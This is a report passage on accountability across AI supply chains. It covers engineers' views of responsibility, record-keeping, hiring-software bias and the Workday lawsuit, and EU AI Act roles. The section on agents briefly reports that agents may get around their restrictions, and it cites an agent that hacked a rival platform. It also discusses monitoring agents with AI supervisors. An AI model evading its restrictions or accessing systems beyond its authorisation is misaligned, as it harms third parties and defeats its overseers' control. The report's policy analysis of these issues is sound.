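Contracts divide responsibility between companies, and engineers also divide it in their minds. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open source projects. They wanted to know why guidelines for engineers on considering possible harms have so little effect.

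Widder and Nafus attribute this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because nobody can keep a whole large system in mind. Widder and Nafus argue that the habit extends from code to people, and that engineers come to see harm as something that happens outside their module.

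The interviewees' views of who was responsible depended on their position in the chain. One person far upstream compared the work to making equipment that produces pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle had assembled translation demos from open source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because it was open source, or for biased translations, because the next engineer would know about bias. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client.

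The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, and wanted even less contact with them. He was more worried about the upstream company, Facebook, because his product ran on its headsets and he did not trust it.

Few of these interviewees seem to have been making excuses. The translation engineer began by apologising for having such a simple project to talk about. Another interviewee said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI.

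In one exception, a client asked a developer's team for what it called "object tracking". The developer looked through the client's videos and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. The system would have recorded someone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person on the team who had watched the videos. They favour "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, under which people answer for the working relationships they have instead of trying to foresee every misuse with a checklist. The garment case supports this, because seeing the people affected changed the developer's mind. It also shows that such accountability is fragile, since the client was free to hire another team.

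The twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is, and they predate ChatGPT. Widder has since found the same pattern among companies. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the conditions of data labellers because a subcontractor employed them, and Nike at first said much the same about sweatshops. Nike later changed its position, which makes the comparison mildly encouraging.

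### Checking customers and tracking data

Cobbe and colleagues discuss several possible ways to extend what actors can see, but do not propose a finished remedy. One is to require AI providers to find out who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must. At the time of the paper, most providers of AI services made few or no such checks. With them, a provider would see its direct customers and possibly the next step in the chain, but not the rest.

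The interviews suggest that such customer checks are feasible and that companies would resist them. The virtual reality company already vetted its buyers and had met most of them in person, but its technical lead said this "doesn't scale". Another interviewee preferred to release software to people who signed up with an email address, so that his company could stay in touch with them. His company also released the same software as open source, and customer checks cannot cover people who download it that way.

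Tracking the data itself could show more distant links in the chain. European law already helps a little by giving people a right to know who has received their personal data. A European patient could ask a hospital where the recording of a consultation went, for example. But if the hospital doesn't know, it may name only categories of recipient, such as "software suppliers", so the right is weakest in long chains, where patients would need it most.

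### Records that change what they record

Better records are the most popular remedy and have the best evidence about side effects. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws on Philip Agre's 1993 concept of "capture", in which organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Accountability capture happens when organisations rearrange work to produce records for those who might hold them to account.

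The process has five phases. An organisation analyses an activity, describes it in units that a computer can log, makes people work in those units, installs the logging, and then uses and revises the records. Attendance monitoring shows that logging can change the behaviour it is meant to record, and that employers may then change what they count. Some employers logged when staff badged into the office. Employees who knew the rule swiped in, stayed briefly and left, which became known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring a visit to last at least two hours.

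To see how common such effects are, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58% |
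| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |

One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Another described an "Orwellian feeling". But of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. Some answers, such as one about taking more care with customers' orders, suggest that respondents were thinking of ordinary business records. The survey is good evidence that records change how people behave, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

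In supply chains, companies' reasons for keeping records may matter more than evasion. Companies mostly keep records for their own purposes, so an outsider who later asks for them gets whatever managers wanted to know. A hospital investigating a wrong dose might find detailed logs of the AI scribe's response times but no record of which version of the model wrote the note. Companies also see only part of the supply chain, and a company that cannot see who might later demand an account does not know which records to keep.

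Records also expose people outside the company that keeps them. In the survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, and 29% said it recorded information about other organisations' employees. A log detailed enough to trace a scribe's error would contain part of the consultation. Patients like those suing in Dayton, who object to a vendor holding their recordings, might also object to accountability that relies on such logs.

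Companies also have a reason not to monitor closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a company that monitors carefully creates evidence of what it knew, and with it a duty to act, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Evidence gathered for one regulator can also establish breaches of another's rules. A duty to keep records would therefore have to specify what the records contain, or companies would benefit from recording little of use.

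### Who can put things right

Seeing the chain is useful only if someone can then act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it with the aim of returning the injured party to its earlier state, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each response must be possible, and the necessary actors must agree to it or be compelled.

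In an invented hospital case, a voice-to-text company updates its model, which improves overall but gets worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents dictate them. The errors enter the patient records. Another company's software reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its estimates become less reliable. Doctors respond too slowly to some patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis software, whose maker may not know that the voice-to-text company exists.

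| Response | Who could supply it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The hospital, by switching off the sepsis or dictation software; the sepsis company, by ignoring dictated notes | Contracts that bundle the products; a replacement that reads the same faulty notes |
| Repair | The voice-to-text company, by correcting its model; the sepsis company, by making its own model more robust | No one has traced the fault, or too few customers complain |
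| Reparation | The company responsible, through damages, refunds or discounts | Lack of proof; a supplier too powerful to need to offer anything |
| Prevention | The records platform and both software companies, by disclosing and testing updates; the hospital, by relying less on the software | Companies that do not know of each other or will not cooperate |

The hospital can stop the harm on its own but cannot repair the cause, and the company that can may not know anything is wrong. The patient has the most to lose but can only demand the four, since a patient cannot supply any of them.

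Hopkins and colleagues then consider different market structures. If one company owns the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault most easily, but outsiders have to rely on it to admit the fault. If one company owns all the models but the records platform stays independent, the platform is well placed to notice a harmful update. In a market of many small companies, a hospital can switch suppliers or insist on a discount, but tracing the fault may be impossible.

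Bargaining power and traceability are thus in tension. If this is right, breaking up the big cloud companies would give their customers more choice without making the chain easier to trace. The argument rests on one hypothetical case, with no interviews or fieldwork, and some details are inconsistent. For example, according to the text, the sepsis company might seek compensation for lost income, but a table of its options lists reparation as irrelevant. The general point is still plausible, and it is a reason not to treat concentration as the only problem.

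### Agents that choose their suppliers while running

A developer wrote the route, or set of possible routes, for each chain described so far. An AI agent instead receives a goal from its user and works out the steps itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. While running, the agent can use information tools, recruit other AI systems as assistants, make payments and start transactions.

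If a hospital tells an agent to arrange a patient's follow-up care, the agent might use a booking service, then a translation tool, then a transport company's agent. The hospital would learn who its suppliers were from the log, if there is one, and the same request might involve different companies the next day. The paper warns that an agent may also recruit an untrustworthy assistant or get around its restrictions. It cites a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform.

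The idea of a site depends on identifiable people making the decisions, so agents make it harder to apply. In the baseline table, the vendor chooses the scribe's components at the integration stage, and a buyer can ask why. When an agent chooses them at run time, no person makes that choice, though people still decide which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The paper argues that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards cannot be enough, and that its user must set technical limits on what it can do. Those limits can go on a map in advance. A list of permitted tools shows how far the chain could extend, at least for the first step. The horizon returns after that, because a recruited agent may have its own list.

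The paper considers three ways for regulators to respond, using British financial regulation as its main example. One is to set requirements for firms' contracts with suppliers. Financial firms that outsource their computing must already ensure that suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access to data and premises. Suppliers began to offer financial firms special terms as a result, so a regulator can evidently give customers bargaining power they would not have had against a standard contract. Providers will probably resist making similar promises about agents, whose actions they cannot predict, and an agent may find a supplier at run time that has promised the firm nothing.

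Another response is to regulate the suppliers directly. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then assess itself every year and take part in crisis simulations. The paper expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. It also foresees objections from foreign governments, and contradictory demands on suppliers if every country does the same.

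The remaining proposal is for supervisors to watch agents while they work, with live access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend the system. People could not keep up with the speed and scale of the agents' work unaided, so the supervisors would largely be AI systems too. They would at least record the chain as it formed, which a map drawn in advance cannot do.

Regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what they see. The paper suggests that only the staff of major AI providers are likely to have it, and that the law might require the providers to analyse the risks to the whole system. On Bovens's definition, such an analysis would be an account, and a regulator that could not judge it would be a weak forum. Microsoft, itself a major provider, funded the project behind the paper, though its authors are responsible for the views in it.

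## Discrimination in hiring software built from several suppliers' parts

Discrimination can go unnoticed when companies have a limited view of one another, even if each has tested its own product. In hiring, the effect can be measured, because US regulators have long had a guideline for comparing how often different groups pass a selection step. Job applicants have also been suing one of the largest vendors since 2023, so there is a court record of how the companies divide the blame.

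### What each company in the chain can see

Hiring software typically extracts facts from an applicant's CV, compares them with the job, ranks the applicants and sets aside those who score below a threshold. A different company may have built each part. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. They also list what vendors, employers, applicants, regulators and auditors each control and lack. The table below builds on their list but separates data suppliers and model providers from the vendor that sells the finished product.

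| Actor | What it controls | What it can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which records it sells or shares | Where its records come from | What a model learns from them |
| Model provider | Training, updates, old versions | Its own test results | The job, the employer's threshold, who gets the job |
| Software vendor | Which models it combines, default settings | Scores, and customers' settings if it hosts the system | Applicants' race or disability, recruiters' reasons |
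| Employer | Whether to buy, which features to use, thresholds, the final choice | Who applied, who advanced, whom it hired | Training data, how the software calculates a score |
| Applicant | What to submit, whether to complain | Their own rejection | Whether software scored them, who else got through |

The employer has the best view of the beginning and end of the hiring process, but it may still lack applicant data it needs for an audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold this data and have no obligation to share it.

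### Four ways to get stuck

Sharma and Molamohammadi searched three academic databases, added audit reports and industry analyses, and read three laws: the EU AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI Act. They did not test any software or measure bias themselves, so their evidence that hiring software discriminates comes from other people's experiments, several of which found racial or gender bias in language models that screen CVs.

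Their own argument is that chains of suppliers cause four connected problems, which they call "convolutions". A parser (the program that reads the CV), a ranking model and an employer's threshold may each look unbiased and still discriminate together, so testing them separately is not enough. Once someone notices the discrimination, no company can tell which part caused it, because each sees only its own. The company legally required to correct the problem may lack the technical means, and the company that has them has no duty to cooperate. As a result, no one has both the information and the control needed to ensure the whole system is fair.

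In an invented case, an employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months later the vendor buys the specialist firm that developed the platform's matching model. The model in use is no longer the version described in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the software is filtering out candidates from certain groups, the vendor blames the employer's threshold and the employer blames the model. Nobody can tell whether the pattern began before the acquisition.

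That last difficulty comes from poor records as much as from the chain. An employer that had saved its pass rates each month could at least see when they changed. Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single actor could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated fully. That claim is hard to reconcile with their main remedy, an audit of the whole system that tests the parts alone and together. With full cooperation, an auditor could presumably carry out that audit. The auditor may well need information from every supplier to explain a disparity, but would need much less to find one.

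The argument about conflicting definitions of fairness is more convincing. One vendor may aim for equal selection rates across groups, another for equal error rates, and a third may exclude race and sex from its model's inputs. In general, a system cannot satisfy all the common definitions at once. If each vendor picks its own, each can truthfully report that it met its target even though the combined system meets none of them. The laws add to the confusion by requiring checks for bias without specifying which definition applies.

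The proposed remedies include quarterly audits, extra audits after each vendor update, logs of which software version made each decision, and contracts that state who must correct what. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe these as normative proposals that nobody has validated in practice. They had no access to vendors' contracts or system designs, and they looked mainly at CV screening in the United States and the EU.

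### Two acceptable stages, one unacceptable process

The US four-fifths guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that its procedure is related to the job.

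In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company that uses one supplier's software to screen CVs and another's to score the applicants who pass.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass stage one | 600 (60%) | 510 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Of those, pass stage two | 300 (50%) | 217 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass both stages | 30% | 21.7% | 0.72 |

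Each supplier's ratio is above 0.8, but the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8 or above, two stages with equal ratios would each need at least 0.894 (the square root of 0.8), and four would each need about 0.946. A limit meant for a whole process is therefore too lax when each supplier applies it to its own part.

Suppliers who test separately miss this because each compares its own result with 0.8, passes, and has no reason to look further. The CV-screening company may not know which scoring product the employer uses.

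Exchanging test results would be of limited help, because the two suppliers' ratios can be multiplied only if the second supplier measures its ratio among people who passed the first stage. A supplier that tests alone will normally use its own sample. Suppose both products mark applicants down for gaps in their employment history, and group B has more of these gaps. The first product will have removed many of the people with gaps, so the second may disadvantage group B less in the real process than it did in testing. With other combinations of products, the second could disadvantage group B more than it did in testing.

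The employer can measure whether the whole system's outcomes differ between groups without seeing any code or training data. It needs only the number of applicants from each group and the number who got through at the end. This requires demographic data, and a small employer may have too few applicants for the figures to mean much. A vendor that hosts the entire process could pool figures from many customers if it had the demographic data. An outside auditor or regulator could do the same, but only with data from the employer or the vendor.

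Measuring the disparity still doesn't settle who should correct it. If the first supplier treated both groups alike, 600 people from group B would reach stage two and 255 would pass, for an overall ratio of 0.85. If the second supplier did so instead, half of the 510 people from group B who reach stage two would pass, which is also 255. Either company alone could bring the process back above the guideline, so each can reasonably ask why it should pay for the correction.

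The law doesn't clearly resolve this either. Sharma and Molamohammadi consider it unclear at which stage regulators measure compliance. The guidelines are somewhat clearer. Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that they call for assessing the total selection process first and then, if it shows adverse impact, the components. In the illustration, an employer that followed this order would find adverse impact overall but two components that each pass. A plaintiff under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, must normally show that each challenged practice causes a disparity. A court may treat the process as one practice only if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and these two can. The plaintiff could still win, because the guidelines allow a smaller gap to count when it is statistically and practically significant, but the case would be harder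 than the overall ratio suggests.

New York City's law could miss the same problem. It requires an annual bias audit of an "automated employment decision tool", and it is unclear whether two linked products are one tool or two. If they are two, the published ratio for each could be 0.85. All the duties fall on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5% of employers had posted an audit report. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

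### Suing the vendor instead of the employers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large American vendor of human resources systems. None of them hired him. According to his complaint, rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

His choice makes sense on a network map, where Workday links all the employers that rejected him. Each employer had rejected him only once or a few times, and could have had its own reasons. But federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not considering him for a job of its own. Mobley's lawyers relied on the words "any agent" in Title VII's definition of an employer, and on similar wording in the age and disability discrimination laws. They argued that when an employer delegates part of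 its hiring to a vendor, the vendor is its agent and is directly liable.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July she accepted the agent theory as plausible because the software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, instead of just applying the employer's criteria. By contrast, a spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its program to sort workers by date of birth. Lin rejected the claims that Workday was an "employment agency" and that it had intended to discriminate. The surviving claim was disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

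One objection to the agent theory is that an agent normally works under someone's control, while an employer cannot inspect how the software calculates a score. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control the vendor even if they rarely use it, since they can switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Where recruiters almost never overrule the software, Chang would treat its recommendation as a decision. This test is sensible, but applying it would require records of how often recruiters overrule the software. The theory moves liability one step up the chain, from employer to vendor, and may well move it no further. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has not agreed to do anything on an employer's behalf, so Chang would not call it an agent.

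### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, which let applicants aged forty and over join the case. Workday objected that its tools affected people differently at different employers, partly because some of the tools learn from each employer's own workforce. Law and the Workplace (2025), an employment law blog, explains that Lin rejected this objection because she found that the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and a common injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms.

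The order did not mean that she thought the claim was true. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the standard at this first step is low, and that the court examines the evidence more closely later, when the defendant asks it to break up the collective. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and Chang suggests the collective could be the largest ever certified. More than 15,000 people have joined.

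A later dispute in the case resembles Sharma and Molamohammadi's invented acquisition. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, a company whose features rate applications and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product on a different technology platform and should stay out of the case. In July 2025 Lin included it, because the collective was defined by what the software did in hiring rather than who had written it. Workday could exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or had not used them to screen anyone. Lin deferred the question of whether the scoring methods differed too much for one case.

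The latest ruling on the claims came on June 22, 2026. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can infer disability or illness from signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure.

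The location of one company's headquarters may therefore determine which law protects an applicant in Ohio or abroad. Workday also argued that it could not be liable under California law if its customer was not. Lin rejected that argument too. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, said the court was treating Workday as potentially responsible for its own conduct. Since October 2025, California regulations have defined an employer's agent to include someone who carries out a traditional hiring function through an automated system.

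### Workday's reply

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to go beyond the age claim and represent whole classes of applicants, who would not have to sign up individually. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases. Workday denies this and says its technology assesses only qualifications. On November 10 it opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

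Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday adds that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Of roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, only 112 had enabled one of the features.

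The point about the 112 employers is serious. A rejection within minutes suggests that a computer was involved, but the computer could have been applying a simple rule that the employer wrote, such as a required licence. An applicant cannot tell the difference. If Lin accepts Workday's view, the complexity of the chain will have made the cause hard to find and also split one large dispute into thousands of small ones, each brought by a person with very little information.

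Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled the AI. Most applications end that way, so people would report mostly rejections whether the system was fair or unfair. According to figures the plaintiffs take from a Workday witness, Workday Recruiting handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) repeats these figures. A useful test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers with the AI features on and at employers with them off.

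Nobody has done that for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### The guideline is on its way out

While the case has grown, the federal government has withdrawn from this area of law. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws on job discrimination, took down its guidance on AI in hiring. An executive order that April directed agencies to make disparate impact a low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

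The EEOC now plans to rescind them. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that a final decision was projected for November, with an effective date in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the four-fifths guideline is still formally in force in December 2026, but the agency most associated with it does not intend to defend it. Other agencies could still apply it.

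Ending the guidelines would not end disparate-impact lawsuits, because Congress wrote that form of liability into Title VII in 1991 and neither the EEOC nor the Justice Department can repeal a statute. Mobley's case depends little on the guidelines, which have never applied to age discrimination, the only claim so far with a certified collective. Chang argues that the agent theory would also survive, because it comes from the wording of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not from EEOC guidance. On the age claim, Workday argued that an earlier ruling in favour of job applicants relied too much on the EEOC's views, but Lin did not accept this.

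Losing the four-fifths guideline as a shared threshold may matter more in practice. Vendors use it to describe their products, and employers use it to decide when to investigate. The guideline was crude, and the two-stage example shows how easily suppliers can misapply it, but without a shared threshold, vendors have more freedom to choose measures that suit them.

### Who could have prevented the harm

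In the two-stage illustration, either supplier could have prevented the harm by improving its own product, and the employer could have done so by replacing one of them. The employer could also have counted the results, and it had the legal duty. If it never counted them, it cannot put all the blame on the supply chain.

The mismatch between power and duty is greater in *Mobley*. If the allegations are true, Workday could have corrected a biased feature for every customer at once, whereas an employer could only have switched it off for its own applicants. Yet the employers' duty is long established, while Workday's depends on a legal theory that has survived motions to dismiss but has not been tested at trial. Mills reports that since October 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used automated software. This gives employers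 there a reason to demand better terms from vendors, but they still cannot repair a model they have no access to. The EU AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, puts duties on both vendors and employers.

The evidence is the weakest part. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, so it should have some relevant results. Its customers know whom they rejected. Applicants know neither the test results nor who else was rejected. Outsiders may soon know less, since the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they could never have identified a biased filter, but they could show outsiders where to start looking.

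In January 2026, job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. They allege that Eightfold compiles profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, and they rely on consumer-reporting laws written for credit files and background checks. Because their claim is about disclosure, they do not have to prove that the software kept anyone from getting a job.

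## How the EU AI Act divides duties among companies, and what it says about testing

In *Mobley*, a judge must decide whether two words in a 1964 statute make a software vendor legally responsible for hiring. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to settle such questions in advance. It assigns legal roles to companies in the value chain, sets duties for each role and lets regulators fine companies that neglect their duties. The Act is in effect a map of the value chain with legal force, so a gap in it matters more than a gap in a researcher's diagram.

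### Roles instead of stages

The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and some AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Hiring software illustrates the main roles.

| Role | Who holds it | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name | The software vendor | Manage risks, check the training data, document and test the system, certify that it complies |
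| Deployer | Whoever uses a system professionally | The employer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep logs, tell workers and applicants |
| Importer | An EU company that brings in a foreign firm's system under that firm's name | A European agent for an American vendor | Check that the provider has completed its assessment and paperwork |
| Distributor | Any other company in the supply chain that makes the system available | A local software dealer | Check the labelling and instructions, stop selling a system that does not comply |
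| General-purpose model provider | Whoever develops such a model and puts it on the market | The company whose language model reads the CVs | Document the model, inform companies that build on it |

One company can hold several roles. An employer that builds and uses its own screening tool is both provider and deployer. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Act applies to providers that supply the European market, wherever they are located.

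The AI value chain includes more kinds of company than the Act has roles for. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Under the Act, a fine-tuner or an integrator may count as a provider, a component supplier or neither, depending on what it does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls the Act's vocabulary unhelpful because "deployer" means the final user, which leaves no word for a company that adapts a model and passes it on. Labelling firms have no role in the Act, which treats labelling as one of the data-preparation steps that the provider must manage.

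People affected by an AI system can complain to a national authority. They can also ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them, if it relied on a system for one of the listed purposes. A rejected job applicant would therefore ask the employer, which may not know the answer. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log the inputs and outputs of a rented AI service, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped a particular result.

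### Three ways to become the provider

A company's role can change after a system is on sale. Article 25, "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", lists three cases in which a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sold a vendor's screening tool under its own name would become the provider, although the agency and the vendor could agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

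A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system stays high-risk. A modification is substantial, roughly, if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. An employer that retrained a vendor's ranking model on its own staff records could well meet this test.

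Finally, a company can become the provider without doing any engineering, if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a personnel manager might paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) concludes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably count as such a change. The employer would then be required to have a risk management process, technical documentation and a compliance assessment for a system it cannot inspect. An AI scribe could also become high-risk if a hospital began using it to rank patients waiting for emergency care.

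Many organisations will presumably cross this line without noticing. On the baseline stage map, the employer stays in the deployment row whatever it does with the chatbot. The Act is more realistic because it assigns roles based on what a company has done to the system.

The Act has a separate rule for AI in physical products. If an AI system is a safety component of a lift, for instance, and reaches the market under the lift maker's name, the lift maker is considered its provider, even if another company wrote the software.

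### What the original provider still owes

When another company takes over as provider of a system, the original company is no longer that system's provider, but it must still cooperate closely with the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. The 2024 text mentioned information, access and assistance only in general terms, which left companies more room to do the minimum.

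It can avoid the duty, however, by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A fair argument for this exception is that a firm selling a chatbot for drafting emails should not have to prepare compliance files for every customer who uses it to screen job applicants.

But a company can very easily use the exception by adding one sentence to its standard terms. Article 25 does not require it to look for customers who ignore that sentence, or to stop serving them, so it could keep collecting fees from a use that its terms forbid.

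### Written agreements with component suppliers

Most high-risk systems contain parts from other companies. Under Article 25(4), the provider and each supplier of a system, model, tool, service, component or process must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

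Such a duty could give customers bargaining power against standard contracts, much as outsourcing rules did for British financial firms. A vendor that asks a large cloud company for test results can now say that the law requires an agreement about them. But the Act's original list of breaches that lead to fines covered the duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers, not those of component suppliers, so a supplier that refuses to sign may risk little more than losing the sale.

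Schnurr describes several chains in which the agreements are hard to make. Microsoft's Copilot is built on OpenAI's models, so a company that builds a high-risk system on Copilot deals with Microsoft, which may not have full information about the model. A provider that rents a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform, and perhaps none with the model's developer or with whoever supplied data for fine-tuning. Agreements are even harder to make for AI agents, because an agent may call a web search service while running, and the service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether Article 25(4) covers such services. Many of them are free to use, but that does not make them open source.

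Schnurr also worries that suppliers will withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duties look uncertain or excessive, which would hurt medicine and other fields. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of papers, and companies like these would gain from light duties. The worry is still reasonable, because hospitals need suppliers who are willing to sell them models.

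Article 25(4) would not help with the earlier hiring example, in which two companies' products each passed the four-fifths guideline but failed it when used together. Neither company supplies the other, so the article does not require an agreement between them. Each is the provider of its own system, and the employer that combined them is normally only the deployer of both.

### What model developers must tell the companies that build on them

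A separate part of the Act puts duties directly on providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, providers must document certain information and take steps to respect copyright law. Article 53 also requires them to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. Its required contents include the permitted uses, the model's architecture and size, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data.

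Unlike Article 25, the Article 53 duty to share model documentation applies even if the finished system is not high-risk, so the vendor of an ordinary AI scribe could rely on it. But neither a hospital that buys the scribe nor a patient has a right to that documentation under Article 53.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

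### The one-third guideline

A company that further trains an existing general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The Act sets no threshold for how much training this takes, so the Commission suggested one in guidelines of July 2025. The company becomes a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 3×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴.

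| Extra training (operations) | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a model provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.3% | No |
| 9×10²³ | 30% | No |
| 1.2×10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

Even in the last case, the duties cover only the modification. For example, the modifier would document its new training data, and the original developer would document the rest.

The guideline is practical because engineers can count operations. But the count measures the computation used to make a change, not the effects of the change. A short round of fine-tuning, far below the threshold, can undo much of a model's safety training. Changes that involve no training, such as new instructions or access to new tools, don't count toward the threshold.

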